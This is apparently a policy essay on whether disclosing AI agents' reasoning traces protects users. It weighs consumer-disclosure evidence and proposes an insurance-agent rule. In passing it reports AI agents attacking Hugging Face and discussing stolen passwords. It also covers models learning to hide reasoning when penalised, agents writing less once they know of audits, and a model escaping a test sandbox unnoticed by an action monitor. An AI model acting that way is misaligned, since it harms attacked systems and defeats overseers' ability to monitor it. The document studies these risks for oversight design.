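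Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the AI analysis was "often missing key details", wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) takes this as a reason to doubt OpenAI's plan to monitor traces with AI models. The doubt is reasonable, but reconstructing a plot among hundreds of agents is much harder than noticing that one agent is discussing stolen passwords. METR also thinks its investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI help, even though a person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

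The public saw less of the traces than the investigators did. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 passages from the traces, but OpenAI allowed only 30 to appear word for word in the published version, to protect its intellectual property. METR paraphrased some of the others, and says it disclosed in the published version any removal by OpenAI that was important to the report's conclusions.

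METR also depends on companies for access, somewhat as an auditor depends on its clients for fees. It took no payment from OpenAI, but it received free computing credits, and OpenAI chose the period under investigation. METR admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its decisions about the report, though it stands by its findings. The agreement for its next investigation, of the incidents at Anthropic, is less restrictive. METR will have at least eight weeks and can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it.

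## What changes after someone has read

The last of the six conditions is that the reader can act on what she has learned. METR read the traces of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but it had no power to retrain or withdraw the agents. Similarly, a householder can do little if she learns about a gap in her insurance only after her basement has flooded.

A disclosure can also work without changing any reader's decision. An insurer might add drain cover to its basic policy because it doesn't want "no drain cover" next to its name in a comparison table. *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures* (Craswell, 2013) distinguishes static disclosures, which help people choose better among the products already on sale, from dynamic disclosures, which give sellers a reason to improve those products. Many rules aim at both effects, but each needs its own test. If every insurer added drain cover, customers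 might go on choosing as before, and a study of their choices would miss the improvement.

### What borrowers and diners did differently

Some of the best evidence on readers' choices comes from payday loans, small loans repaid on the borrower's next payday. American lenders typically charge $15 to $17 for every $100 borrowed, an annual rate of more than 400%. The law already requires lenders to state that rate, but many borrowers confuse it with the fee and think it is 15%.

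For *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases and Payday Borrowing*, Bertrand and Morse (2009) worked with a national payday lending chain that gives borrowers their cash in an envelope. Each day for two weeks, the researchers randomly assigned each of 77 stores either the usual plain envelope or an envelope with one of three messages. They then followed the borrowers for about four months.

| Message on the envelope | Fall in borrowing per pay cycle |
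|---|---|
| Total fees in dollars, next to the cost of the same debt on a credit card | $55 (23%) |
| Annual rate, next to the rates on car loans, credit cards and mortgages | $38 (16%) |
| How many times people typically renew a loan before repaying it | $28 (12%) |

The dollar message showed that borrowing $300 costs $45 for two weeks and $270 for three months, compared with $2.50 and $15 on a credit card. Borrowers who received it were 5.9 percentage points less likely to borrow in later pay cycles, a relative fall of 11%. (The published version of the paper gives 5.4 points.) Some customers also got a savings planner, which made no difference.

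This is a real success for a few lines of print, but about nine in ten of the people who would have borrowed again still did. The records also covered only one lender, so a borrower who went to a competitor would look like someone who had stopped borrowing. Credit Slips' *Disclosure 2.5* (2013) adds that the experiment held the lender's behaviour constant. A lender required to use these envelopes permanently might try to win the business back.

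A larger trial with credit cards in Mexico had much weaker results. Seira, Elizondo and Laguna-Müggenburg (2017), in *Are Information Disclosures Effective?*, sampled 167,190 cards held by a bank's riskier customers and mailed messages to a random subset of the cardholders. The cards charged an average of 44% interest a year, and only 3% of the customers surveyed claimed to know their exact rate. Telling customers their rate had no effect on their debts, their late payments or whether they switched cards.

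Other messages did slightly better. Warning customers against overconfidence about repaying their debt reduced it by 0.7%, or about 125 pesos on an average debt of 17,800. A picture suggesting that a customer was riskier than similar people reduced late payments by 8.2%, but one suggesting that she was safer raised them by 7.6%. All of these effects disappeared within a month or two.

Differences in the borrowers' circumstances may explain the gap. The payday borrowers decided each payday whether to borrow again, and they got the message with their cash. The Mexican customers owed about two months' income on their cards, so many probably couldn't have paid off the debt whatever they learned. Some may never have opened the letter, which looked like an ordinary monthly statement.

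Calorie labels also have a small effect, but researchers are unusually sure of it. Clarke, Pechey and colleagues (2025), in *Calorie (energy) labelling for changing selection and consumption of food or alcohol*, combined 16 randomised studies with 9,850 participants. For a 600-calorie meal, labels led people to choose 11 fewer calories, a 1.8% reduction. Cochrane's *Calorie labelling leads to modest reductions in selection and consumption* compares this reduction to two almonds. The evidence that people ate 35 fewer calories is weaker.

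Ben-Shahar and Schneider object that people who order less at a meal eat more between meals. Most of the studies of eating were short laboratory experiments, which can't settle whether this happens. If the effect lasts, even a reduction of two almonds a meal could matter across a whole population, as Clarke and colleagues point out.

All these messages were short, and the successful ones reached people as they were making a choice. A long reasoning trace that the householder can open after her agent has bought the policy has neither advantage.

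### A disclosure rule and fee limits in one law

A US law of 2009, the Credit Card Accountability Responsibility and Disclosure (CARD) Act, contained both a disclosure rule and limits on fees. Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues (2015), in *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, studied both with data on 160 million credit card accounts at the eight largest American banks. The law covered consumer cards but not small-business cards, which had followed the same trends until then. That allowed a calculation known as difference-in-differences:

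Effect of the law = change for consumer cards − change for small-business cards

The subtraction removes anything that affected both kinds of card equally, such as a recession.

The fee limits saved consumers an estimated $11.9 billion a year. Banks had warned that they would have to recover the money in other ways, but Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that banks raised interest rates or lent less. Their best estimate is that higher interest offset none of the savings, though they can't rule out an offset of up to 61%, which would still leave consumers saving about $4.6 billion a year.

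The disclosure rule required each monthly statement to show the cost of making only the minimum payments and the monthly payment that would clear the debt in three years. The share of customers paying at that three-year rate rose by 0.4 percentage points, from 5.3%. This saved at most about $57 million a year in interest, and the fee limits saved about 200 times as much.

That ratio is weak evidence about disclosure in general, because the two rules dealt with different problems. Congress might have saved customers more with a disclosure about fees, or less with a limit on a rarer charge. Also, many customers who banked online would have seen the new figures only if they opened their full statement.

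The fee limits didn't take away all choice either. Banks could still charge a fee for going over the credit limit, but only if the customer had explicitly agreed to it in advance. Among customers with low credit scores, these fees fell more than any others. A customer who never read anything was therefore safe from the fee, whereas a disclosure would have protected her only if she had read and acted on it. A similar rule for agents would forbid them to reduce a customer's insurance cover unless she had agreed, so the householder would keep her cover for drains without reading a trace.

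### The restaurants of Los Angeles

For years, restaurant hygiene grades were the favourite example of a disclosure that improves sellers' behaviour. In November 1997, a television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy kitchens in Los Angeles. Two months later, the county began giving each restaurant a grade card after its hygiene inspection, and more and more of the county's cities required restaurants to display it in the window.

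Jin and Leslie (2003) reported in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* that restaurant hygiene grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. After the cards were introduced, restaurants with an A took in 5% more revenue than those with a B, although revenue had not responded to hygiene scores before. They also reported that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%.

The hospital result was important because higher scores might mean only that inspectors had become more lenient. If fewer people were falling ill, the kitchens had presumably become cleaner. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world later adopted restaurant grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that the hospital result had been cited in 61% of the debates it identified.

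Ho and colleagues had planned to use hospital admissions in their own Seattle experiment, and were puzzled by how much the numbers fluctuated. They replaced the original five years of hospital data with records going back to 1983. These showed that southern California had a huge salmonella outbreak that peaked in 1994, well before the grades began, and then faded.

The original study had compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, much of which the outbreak had hit less hard. Ho and colleagues compared it with the other southern counties, which had not changed their grading. Using the same five years as the original study, they found that average admissions fell by about 17% in both Los Angeles and those counties, so the difference-in-differences estimate is roughly zero. When they applied the original method to southern counties without new grades, it produced an apparent effect there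 too.

In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) agreed that the fall in Los Angeles was not significantly larger than in the rest of southern California, but said it was still pronounced compared with the centre and north of the state. They suggested that the new rule might also have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties. An opposing response, *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, says the effect disappears when two more years of earlier data are included. Ho and colleagues have the better case, because grades that began in 1998 can't explain a decline that began in 1994.

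Nobody in this exchange overturned the findings on scores and revenue. But without the hospital result, it's harder to know what the higher scores mean. The Transparency Policy Project notes that Ho found grade inflation in San Diego, and grades could have been inflated in Los Angeles too.

Diners seem to respond to hygiene scores. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, found that posting the scores on Yelp reduced people's intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12%, compared with higher-scoring ones. A prominent warning reduced those intentions by a further 9%. Restaurants that got a warning were also less likely to get a second one, which suggests they cleaned up, though the inspectors may have been more lenient the next time.

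### What polluters did when they had to report

Since 1987, American factories have had to report their toxic chemical releases to a public register, the Toxics Release Inventory. Releases later fell, and *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* recalls that many lawyers and regulators saw this as the start of a new era in environmental law.

*Information Disclosure Policy* compares two ways state governments used the register. Some republished the raw figures for local factories, which then released fewer pounds of chemicals, but the risk to people's health hardly changed. Others analysed the figures and published reports on them, and the health risk fell significantly. One possible reason is that a pound of one chemical can do far more harm than a pound of another, so a factory can lower its total without cutting its most dangerous releases. An AI company could likewise lower a published count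 of suspicious traces by eliminating the many trivial ones and leaving the few serious ones.

Large American power plants must also report their greenhouse gases. *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* found that plants covered by the rule cut their carbon dioxide emission rates by 7%, with a larger effect at plants owned by listed companies. But some owners also had smaller, exempt plants, and according to the Niskanen Center, emission rates at those plants rose by 25% to 60%. Because these plants are small, the increases may amount to much less carbon dioxide than the percentages suggest. Still, companies evidently cared enough about the published figures to shift some of their pollution to plants that didn't have to report.

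Tomar (2023) found that thousands of industrial facilities under the same programme cut their emissions by 7.9% after the data came out. He attributes this to benchmarking, in which each facility uses its competitors' figures to judge its own performance. If he is right, disclosure can improve a company's conduct by giving it information it lacked, even if no customer or campaigner complains.

### Have Ben-Shahar and Schneider overreached?

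Craswell agrees with roughly 85% of what Ben-Shahar and Schneider say, but he thinks their claim that disclosure almost never works is far too broad. He mainly objects that they never say what would count as success, since every disclosure fails if the standard is high enough. He also notes that they mention some moderate successes, especially of rating systems, but quickly move on.

*Disclosure as Distribution*, an essay that responds to both sides, objects on more philosophical grounds that some people believe a patient has a right to know the risks of her operation whether or not the information changes her decision. For them, a consent form may have served its purpose even if she ignores it. Someone could defend readable reasoning in the same way, but the defence would no longer rest on the claim that it improves decisions.

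Ginger Jin, one of the two economists behind the original restaurant study, argued in an essay for The Regulatory Review that Ben-Shahar and Schneider wrongly assume that disclosure works only through consumers. When large water utilities had to tell customers about contaminants, their violations fell by 30% to 44%, although households can hardly switch to another water supply. Dialysis clinics with poor published ratings later had lower death rates, although the ratings didn't affect how many patients they had. The clinic evidence is weaker than the water evidence, because clinics tend to do better after an unusually bad year, so some of their improvement may be luck.

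Another essay in The Regulatory Review criticizes the book for confusing mandated disclosures with terms that companies write to protect themselves, such as Apple's long iTunes conditions. The same objection applies to using software licences as evidence about mandated disclosure. But it has limited force on whether people read, because a shopper with only a minute to spare is unlikely to read a long text more carefully just because the law requires companies to provide it.

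Ben-Shahar and Schneider answered their critics in *Response to Disclosurites*, published in The Regulatory Review. They say they never claimed that all disclosure must always fail. In their view, the few modest successes are so "dwarfed" by major failures that the method must be fundamentally defective. They also say their book isn't about reports to the government, such as emissions reports to the environmental regulator, because these serve direct regulation.

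Their argument applies directly to a duty to show AI reasoning traces to users. It doesn't cover a duty to keep traces for regulators and investigators, so their evidence doesn't show that such a duty would fail.

The field evidence supports what Ben-Shahar and Schneider say about readers. Disclosure had small or short-lived effects in Mexico and with the CARD Act's repayment figures, and calorie labels had tiny effects. The payday envelopes worked better, but researchers had designed them to address mistakes borrowers were known to make, and few mandated disclosures are designed that way. Small effects may still be worth having when a message costs almost nothing.

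The evidence on disclosers favours the critics, though less clearly than they once thought. The most impressive result from the best-known example has not held up, and the power companies' cuts were partly an illusion. But the water and pollution results are too large to ignore. Nobody has counted the successes in a random sample of disclosure laws, so the claim that failures far outnumber them is an impression, though one formed by people who have read many studies.

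### Disclosure as a substitute for regulation

Another criticism is that disclosure does fail, and that lawmakers are to blame for relying on it. The Regulatory Review's *Mistaking the Symptom for the Disease* (2015) calls disclosure "a fig leaf for not regulating". It discusses Ms Castellana, whose car dealer let her take a car home before a lender had approved the loan, then backed out of the deal. A clearer form wouldn't have solved her problem. On this view, the law should ban dealers from selling cars that way.

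Radin raises a related objection. According to the Consumer Law & Policy Blog's *Radin Essay on Ben-Shahar's & Schneider's Book on Disclosure*, many disclosure rules exist because companies wrote bad terms when they were free to write their own. Repealing the rules would leave those terms in place. According to a favourable Cato Institute review, Ben-Shahar and Schneider would abolish mandated disclosure without replacing it, because it does so little that few people would miss it.

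Their later reply is closer to their critics' position. In it they ask supporters of disclosure to offer lawmakers alternatives that deal more directly with the problems, and complain that disclosure gives lawmakers an easy escape. The CARD Act shows how much a direct rule can be worth. It also shows that lawmakers who require disclosure don't always stop there, since Congress passed the fee limits and the disclosure requirements in the same law.

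Lawmakers could also use a rule on readable reasoning to claim they had acted without regulating what agents do. For example, they could make companies publish traces but leave it to other laws to deal with agents that break into other people's computers.

### What each reader could do with a bad trace

The householder has the most options before her agent signs. If she sees then that the policy excludes backed-up drains, she can pay the extra $90 or keep her old insurer. Afterwards, she has to hope she can cancel or add the cover before anything goes wrong. Some other errands, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

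The earlier rule for when a trace is worth reading assumed that she could still act. Let u be the chance that she can. Reading is then worthwhile only if:

q × d × u × L > t × w

Here q is the chance that the trace contains a problem, d is the chance that the reader notices it, L is what she gains if she can fix it, and t × w is the cost of her time. In the suspicious purchase example, reading the trace was worth $15 and cost $4. If only one purchase in five can still be changed by the time she reads, reading is worth $3, which is less than it costs, so she should skip even the suspicious trace.

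She could also switch to another company's agent. But she learns little from one bad purchase about how often her agent makes mistakes, and even less about whether a competitor's would do better.

A borrower refused a loan by an agent could use the trace to contest the decision if it showed a factual mistake, such as confusing her with someone of the same name, or a factor the law forbids. If the agent had applied a lawful rule to correct facts, the trace would only confirm the refusal. But existing laws give her an explanation rather than the trace, so she would probably never see the evidence of a mix-up unless the lender or a regulator looked for it.

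The company can do far more than any single customer, because it can fix the agent for everyone. Suppose 100,000 people buy insurance through the agent, and 3,000 of them lose cover that they wanted. If one customer in a hundred reads the trace and half of those readers notice and fix the problem, 15 people get their cover back. If the company instead reads a sample of traces, finds the pattern, and halves the number of such purchases by making the agent ask first, it helps 1,500 people. (These numbers are invented, but the gap would be large under most plausible assumptions.)

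The company might instead train the agent to stop mentioning the drains. The trace would look the same as if the agent had improved, so somebody would have to check the actual policies.

A regulator can fine a company or order it to change its product only if the company has broken a rule. When OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor, the model had not fallen below any minimum set by law. Los Angeles gave restaurants hygiene grades but also enforced a minimum standard, so its inspectors could penalize a dirty restaurant themselves instead of relying on diners to avoid it.

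### Would developers behave better if they expected readers?

No published study seems to have measured whether AI developers change their conduct when they expect outsiders to read their agents' traces, so the evidence is limited to a few events.

The most suggestive example is Anthropic's search of its transcripts, which began two days after OpenAI disclosed a security incident. This looks like benchmarking, with one company's disclosure prompting another to check itself. The timing doesn't prove it, and Anthropic may have been reacting more to the seriousness of the attack than to the prospect of public scrutiny. But if OpenAI had kept quiet, Anthropic would have had less reason to look.

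By contrast, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite the scrutiny that followed its disclosure. That scrutiny may still affect the next model.

Developers have a weaker incentive than restaurants had. A diner avoids a restaurant graded B because she doesn't want to get ill. Trace monitoring often protects other people, such as the owners of systems an agent might attack, so the householder has little reason to pay more for an agent that is easier to monitor. Investors and lawmakers are more likely to care, much as shareholder pressure may explain the larger cuts at listed companies' power plants. But they would need comparable figures, and developers currently choose their own tests.

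Letting companies decide whether to publish would make comparison even harder. Jin describes a county in Arizona that let restaurants choose whether to post their grades. Only 57.6% of inspections led to a posted grade, and 48% of the restaurants that didn't post one had earned an A, so diners couldn't treat a missing grade as a bad sign. In Los Angeles, voluntary and mandatory display had similar effects on hygiene scores, but restaurants there may have expected display to become mandatory soon.

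The power plants also suggest that a developer might move its risks to agents a rule doesn't cover. If the rule covered only agents that customers use, a company could monitor those closely and run less careful experiments internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were on internal research runs, which OpenAI had been monitoring less closely than its coding agents.

With agents, the model as well as the company may change its behavior when someone reads the traces. Audits could make a developer more careful, but its agents could also learn about the audits and write less in their traces. A regulator that looked only at the traces might see fewer problems and not know which change was responsible.

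A regulator could learn more by choosing some kinds of errand at random, announcing audits for those, and then making test purchases of every kind. If agents left fewer customers with hidden gaps on the audited errands than on the others, the prospect of a reader would have made a difference to customers. The test would probably understate the effect, since one model may handle all the errands, and an improvement made for the auditors could spread to the unaudited ones.

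## Design lessons tried on a draft rule

Some disclosure rules work, so a regulator can look for what they have in common before drafting a new one. In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) compared 18 policies, 15 of them American, on subjects from company accounts to workplace chemicals. They call such policies targeted transparency because each makes organisations publish particular facts for a particular purpose, such as preventing injuries. They say they began as sceptics and became pragmatists after finding both costly failures and clear successes.

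### When disclosure tends to work

Disclosure policies succeeded when they gave people useful, easily understood information at the time and place of a decision they were already making. A grade in a restaurant's window reaches diners at the door, while one in an online database reaches only those who look it up. American employers must post safety sheets about dangerous chemicals, but in one study workers understood only about 60% of the contents. Even a worker who understands a sheet may be unable to change jobs or persuade her manager to use another chemical.

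The discloser then has to notice how readers respond, and have a reason and the means to change. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) gives examples of how this can fail. A carmaker that loses sales over a bad safety rating may need three or four years to redesign the car, and a hospital may have no way to learn that its error rate worries patients. But disclosers sometimes act before readers can respond, as when American manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the first figures came out.

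Weil, Fung and colleagues (2006), in *The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies*, call this fit with both sides' decisions the most important condition for success, after checking it against earlier research on eight policies. Eight policies is a small sample, and the same team judged both how well the information fitted and how well each policy worked. They also counted the Los Angeles restaurant grades among their main successes partly because of the fall in hospital admissions, which later research undermined. A regulator should therefore treat their conditions as a useful checklist, not as a tested theory.

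AI agents that help people choose insurance do well on this checklist. The householder is already choosing a policy when her agent needs an answer. If she turns down its suggestion, the developer's software can record that at once, whereas a carmaker has to guess why its sales fell.

### A rule that sounds reasonable

Suppose that, after many complaints about lost cover, an insurance regulator proposes this rule: "The agent shall display its full reasoning to the customer before signing." The rule meets the timing condition, because the customer can still change the purchase, but it does badly on the other five.

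The draft rule is meant to stop people losing cover they want, but it requires reasoning instead of a list of what they would lose. An agent that never considered drains could comply by showing reasoning that didn't mention them. A broker that rents its model may receive only summaries of the reasoning and so be unable to comply. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), some of Anthropic's most capable models omit even the summaries by default.

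Traces are fairly specific today but may become less so. A developer that expects every customer and her lawyer to read them has a reason to train the agent not to write sentences like "she seems to care most about price". Nobody could easily check whether such a sentence gave the agent's real reason, and on an errand this easy the agent may not need to write its reason down at all.

Few customers would read several pages before each signature, and the rule can't help those who don't. Customers who did read them might not judge much better, since people who saw a reasoning trace in Palod and colleagues' experiment still accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

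### The rule rewritten

A better version would have eight parts:

1. The agent may not sign a policy that reduces the customer's cover unless she has approved that particular reduction.
2. When it asks, it shows her only the choices that need her decision, with their prices and any assumption it has made about what she wants.
3. The developer keeps the raw trace, the action log and the model, without displaying them to the customer. It stores the log where the agent can't alter it.
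4. The insurance regulator, and auditors it names, may read these records.
5. The developer may not train the model to make its traces look better.
6. Separate software checks the agent's self-report against the log before the customer receives it.
7. The regulator tests the customer's notice on real readers before adopting the rule.
8. The regulator reviews the rule after a year.

### A limit on what the agent may sign

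The limit on signing has the best evidence behind it, and it protects even customers who read nothing. The CARD Act's fee limits saved American cardholders far more than its repayment figures did. This is strong evidence that direct limits can work, but it comes from credit cards, where lawmakers knew exactly which fees they wanted to restrict.

Congress also chose a direct rule for lead in petrol, rather than labelling leaded petrol and letting drivers choose. Lead can damage children's nervous systems, and according to *Targeted Transparency in the Information Age*, the last chapter of *Full Disclosure*, legislators would not accept a result in which some communities breathed more of it than others. Home insurance is a milder case. Some people sensibly want less cover, so banning cheap policies would go too far, and requiring their consent is enough.

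With this limit, the householder does reasonably well even if she ignores every message. Her agent can't buy the $1,140 policy without asking her, but it can add the drain cover for $90, bringing the total to $1,230, which still saves her $220 a year.

The main danger is that she will approve everything out of habit. In Yan's study, users had approved most of the unwanted actions that went ahead. The request should therefore name the drains, and the regulator should list the kinds of cover that count, so the agent doesn't ask about trivial differences in wording.

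### What the customer sees

The householder's notice could explain in four short sentences that her present policy covers damage from backed-up drains, that the $1,140 policy does not, that adding this cover costs $90 a year, and that the agent has assumed she cares most about price.

The evidence for such a notice is moderate. Claude Code's users push back on plans much more often than on permission prompts, and the payday envelopes changed what some borrowers did, but neither finding involves insurance. The sentence about the agent's assumption has the weakest support, because in the small study of Microsoft's browser agent, a design that listed assumptions didn't help people catch more errors.

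Somebody also has to decide which choices to include in the notice. In Sun and colleagues' test, monitors were poor at identifying the decisions a user would question. Comparing two insurance policies should be easier, because a program can check each cover in the old policy against the new one. The notice should be based on this kind of comparison rather than the agent's judgment, because the agent had already judged the drains unimportant.

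### Records for reviewers

The case for keeping traces as well as logs is growing, because monitoring actions alone now gives less protection than it did. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, described by iFeng Tech, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. These figures exclude the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, and the institute tested a version without its usual safeguards. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps.

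Traces have limits too. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found that monitors reading traces can miss what influenced a model even when the model needs its written reasoning to do the task, though the experiments covered only harmless behaviour. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) treats trace monitoring as one of several layers of protection.

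There is good evidence that keeping traces helps in investigating serious misconduct, since METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack showed how much investigators can learn from them. Nobody has tested whether traces also help an auditor find bad insurance purchases, but storing them is cheap. A 30,000-word trace takes up about 180 kilobytes, so a million of them would fit on an ordinary external hard drive. Keeping an old model in working order would cost more.

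Records are useful only if somebody has a reason to read them. *Targeted Transparency in the Information Age* cites the Community Reinvestment Act, an American law on bank lending that gives local groups an incentive to watch what banks disclose about their mortgages. An insurance regulator has a similar reason to read records, because it receives the complaints. The rule should also give reviewers a right of access, since METR had to negotiate for its access and OpenAI restricted what METR could publish. Redwood Research has proposed a workable arrangement for companies' monitorability tests, in which outside experts see the unredacted results and publish their findings with trade secrets removed.

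The support for relying on named reviewers is mixed. Enron had plenty of professional readers, and most of them missed the problem.

### Honest traces and checked reports

OpenAI's experiments are strong evidence that penalising bad thoughts in a trace can teach a model to hide them. It is less clear how much a ban on tidying traces would achieve. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* lists four threats to traces besides the one in its title: pressure from monitors during training, accidental leaks of traces to graders, reasoning that never becomes text, and the effect of grading answers that come from the same model as the trace. A ban could address monitor pressure and, if developers check their systems properly, most leaks, but it would not address the last two.

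The rule should forbid developers from rewarding or penalising a trace for what it admits, but still let them train on traces to make them more informative, as Bakker and Anwar did. To enforce this, the rule would have to make developers record which graders could read traces, because Anthropic and OpenAI both discovered only after training that traces had leaked to graders.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study is strong evidence, at least for coding, that customers need more than an agent's self-report. It is much weaker evidence that software can check every claim, because its AI checker was far too lenient. The rule should therefore start with claims that a simple program can check, such as the price, the policy signed, and whether the agent opened both sets of terms. For the claim of "similar cover", the program could insert the result of the policy comparison.

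### Testing the notice and reviewing the rule

The FTC's mortgage experiment is good evidence for testing a notice before requiring it, although it measured what people understood, not which loans they chose. A more realistic test would let people's choices affect what they are paid, as in experiments described on Oxford Law Blogs, where more than 3,500 people chose among three $100 gift cards with different fees and delays. The researchers also asked whether clearer disclosures help all consumers equally, which an insurance regulator should check for older customers and people with little English.

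A useful test needs enough people. To compare a group that sees the new notice with a group that doesn't, the number needed in each group is roughly:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the share of people who spot the lost cover without the notice, and p₂ is the share who spot it with the notice. The 7.84 comes from the conventional choices of a 5% risk of seeing an effect that isn't there and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The regulator needs about 290 people in each group to detect a rise from 20% to 30%, and about 1,090 in each to detect a rise to only 25%.

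The test should include some good purchases so that the regulator can count how many of them the notice deters. The regulator should also decide in advance what result would be good enough. Otherwise the notice's supporters could call any improvement a success, and critics could dismiss whatever the test finds as a failure.

The evidence for an early review date is strong. The UK AI Security Institute's forecast of how oversight would weaken was already partly too optimistic seven months later, when Taylor and colleagues reported their results in December 2026. OpenAI expects oversight to keep weakening. *Targeted Transparency in the Information Age* warns that disclosure systems can become a "tyranny of outdated benchmarks" and recommends paying for regular analysis and revision.

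A review date also eases a problem that Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe. Regulators who act early may entrench policies that don't work, but waiting may leave people unprotected. The customer's notice should lapse after a year unless the regulator renews it, because disclosure rules otherwise tend to pile up. The duty to keep records should continue until the regulator replaces it, because nobody can recover a deleted trace.

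### What readable models cost

Developers may object that readable reasoning is expensive. The size of this monitorability tax depends on what they could build instead. One alternative is a looped model, which passes text through the same block of layers several times before writing anything. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...*, reports that studies have found that looped models can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. By those figures, an ordinary model would need 2 to 10 times as much computing power as a looped one.

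A customer saving $220 on insurance might not mind if the computing cost $1 instead of 10 cents, but the difference would matter a lot to a company running billions of tasks. Readable reasoning may currently cost far less than ten times as much as unreadable reasoning, though. OpenAI's chief scientist says the company limited the looping in Astra to keep its reasoning legible, so a developer can apparently get some of the savings from looping without giving up readable text.

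Other evidence is mixed. *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world* (2026) suggests that a design built from separate modules might add only a few percentage points of overhead, but the design is a proposal, and the figure comes from similar approaches. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found only a weak and inconsistent link between how capable small models were and how easy they were to monitor, which suggests the two need not conflict. However, one of its most monitorable models also became much worse at its tasks. Nobody yet knows how large the tax will be for the best models.

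The rewritten rule avoids most of this cost because it doesn't require any particular design. It still requires storage, audits and software checks, but some developers already pay for more than that. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company monitors all outside customers' use of Astra with tools, at "significant compute cost".

However, a developer could follow the rule to the letter while moving its agent's reasoning out of the text. An insurance regulator could refuse to approve agents whose traces its auditors can't use, but it can't decide how the most advanced models are built. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by Kahn, wants an industry-wide standard with careful technical specifications, because other companies might go further than OpenAI. Such a standard would face the full tax.

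### Trade secrets and copying

Davies and Bearman accept that the risk of rivals copying a model is a legitimate reason to keep its raw traces private. This is a good objection to the original draft, which would have given traces to every customer, including competitors posing as customers. It is much weaker against a rule that lets an auditor read a few hundred traces under a duty of confidence, because copying a model from its traces takes a great many of them.

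Keeping reasoning traces confidential may even help keep them readable. Kahn points out that a model that hides part of its reasoning is harder to copy, so a developer required to publish its traces would have one more reason to build that kind of model.

Regulators still shouldn't accept every claim of secrecy. *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) argues that companies' worries about trade secrets, and about people gaming a system once they know how it works, can mask self-serving behaviour. It would base the duty to disclose on the pattern of a system's errors and the accuracy of its proxies, the stand-ins it uses for what it needs to know. The householder's agent used low price as a proxy for what she wanted. If that proxy often fails, and the failures usually benefit an insurer that pays the developer, the auditor has a strong claim to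 see the reasoning. The regulator or a court, not the developer, should settle disputes about what stays secret.

### Personal data in stored traces

An insurance trace may contain the householder's address, her past claims and the agent's guesses about her finances. A million such traces would attract thieves, and most of the traces would never help anyone. This objection is harder to answer than the one about trade secrets, because the risk falls on the customers the rule is supposed to protect.

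A shorter storage period would reduce the risk, but people often discover a gap in cover only when something goes wrong. For a one-year policy, the developer might keep the full records until the policy has ended and the deadline for claims has passed, then delete all but a small random sample. It could also encrypt the traces and remove names before an auditor sees them. But it is difficult to remove every clue to someone's identity, and doing so could also remove the facts that explain the agent's choice.

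Shen and colleagues note that in the EU, Article 13 of the GDPR requires organisations to tell people, when collecting their data, why they are collecting it. The customer should therefore learn before the agent starts that auditors may read its records. The rule should also bar the developer from using the stored copies for advertising or pricing. The customer may also have a right to a copy of the personal data in her trace, so the regulator can't promise developers that customers will never see a trace.

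### Could the rule backfire?

One of the IAPS researchers who proposed ways to preserve readable reasoning has also worried that doing so could make things more dangerous. If developers agreed to avoid designs that reason without text and the agreement collapsed after a few years, they might all rush to apply their accumulated computing power to those designs, and AI capabilities could jump suddenly. The researcher is undecided but still leans towards trying to preserve readable reasoning, because even a few more years of insight into how models think could be valuable.

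The insurance rule poses little risk of this kind because it doesn't hold back any design. The risk is much more serious with a general ban on unreadable models. A fixed expiry date could make the rush worse, because every company would know when it could start and could prepare in advance. Lawmakers could reduce the risk by relaxing the ban in small steps and letting outsiders test each new design before developers scale it up. They would also need to keep funding research on monitoring models that don't reason in text, in case the ban fails.
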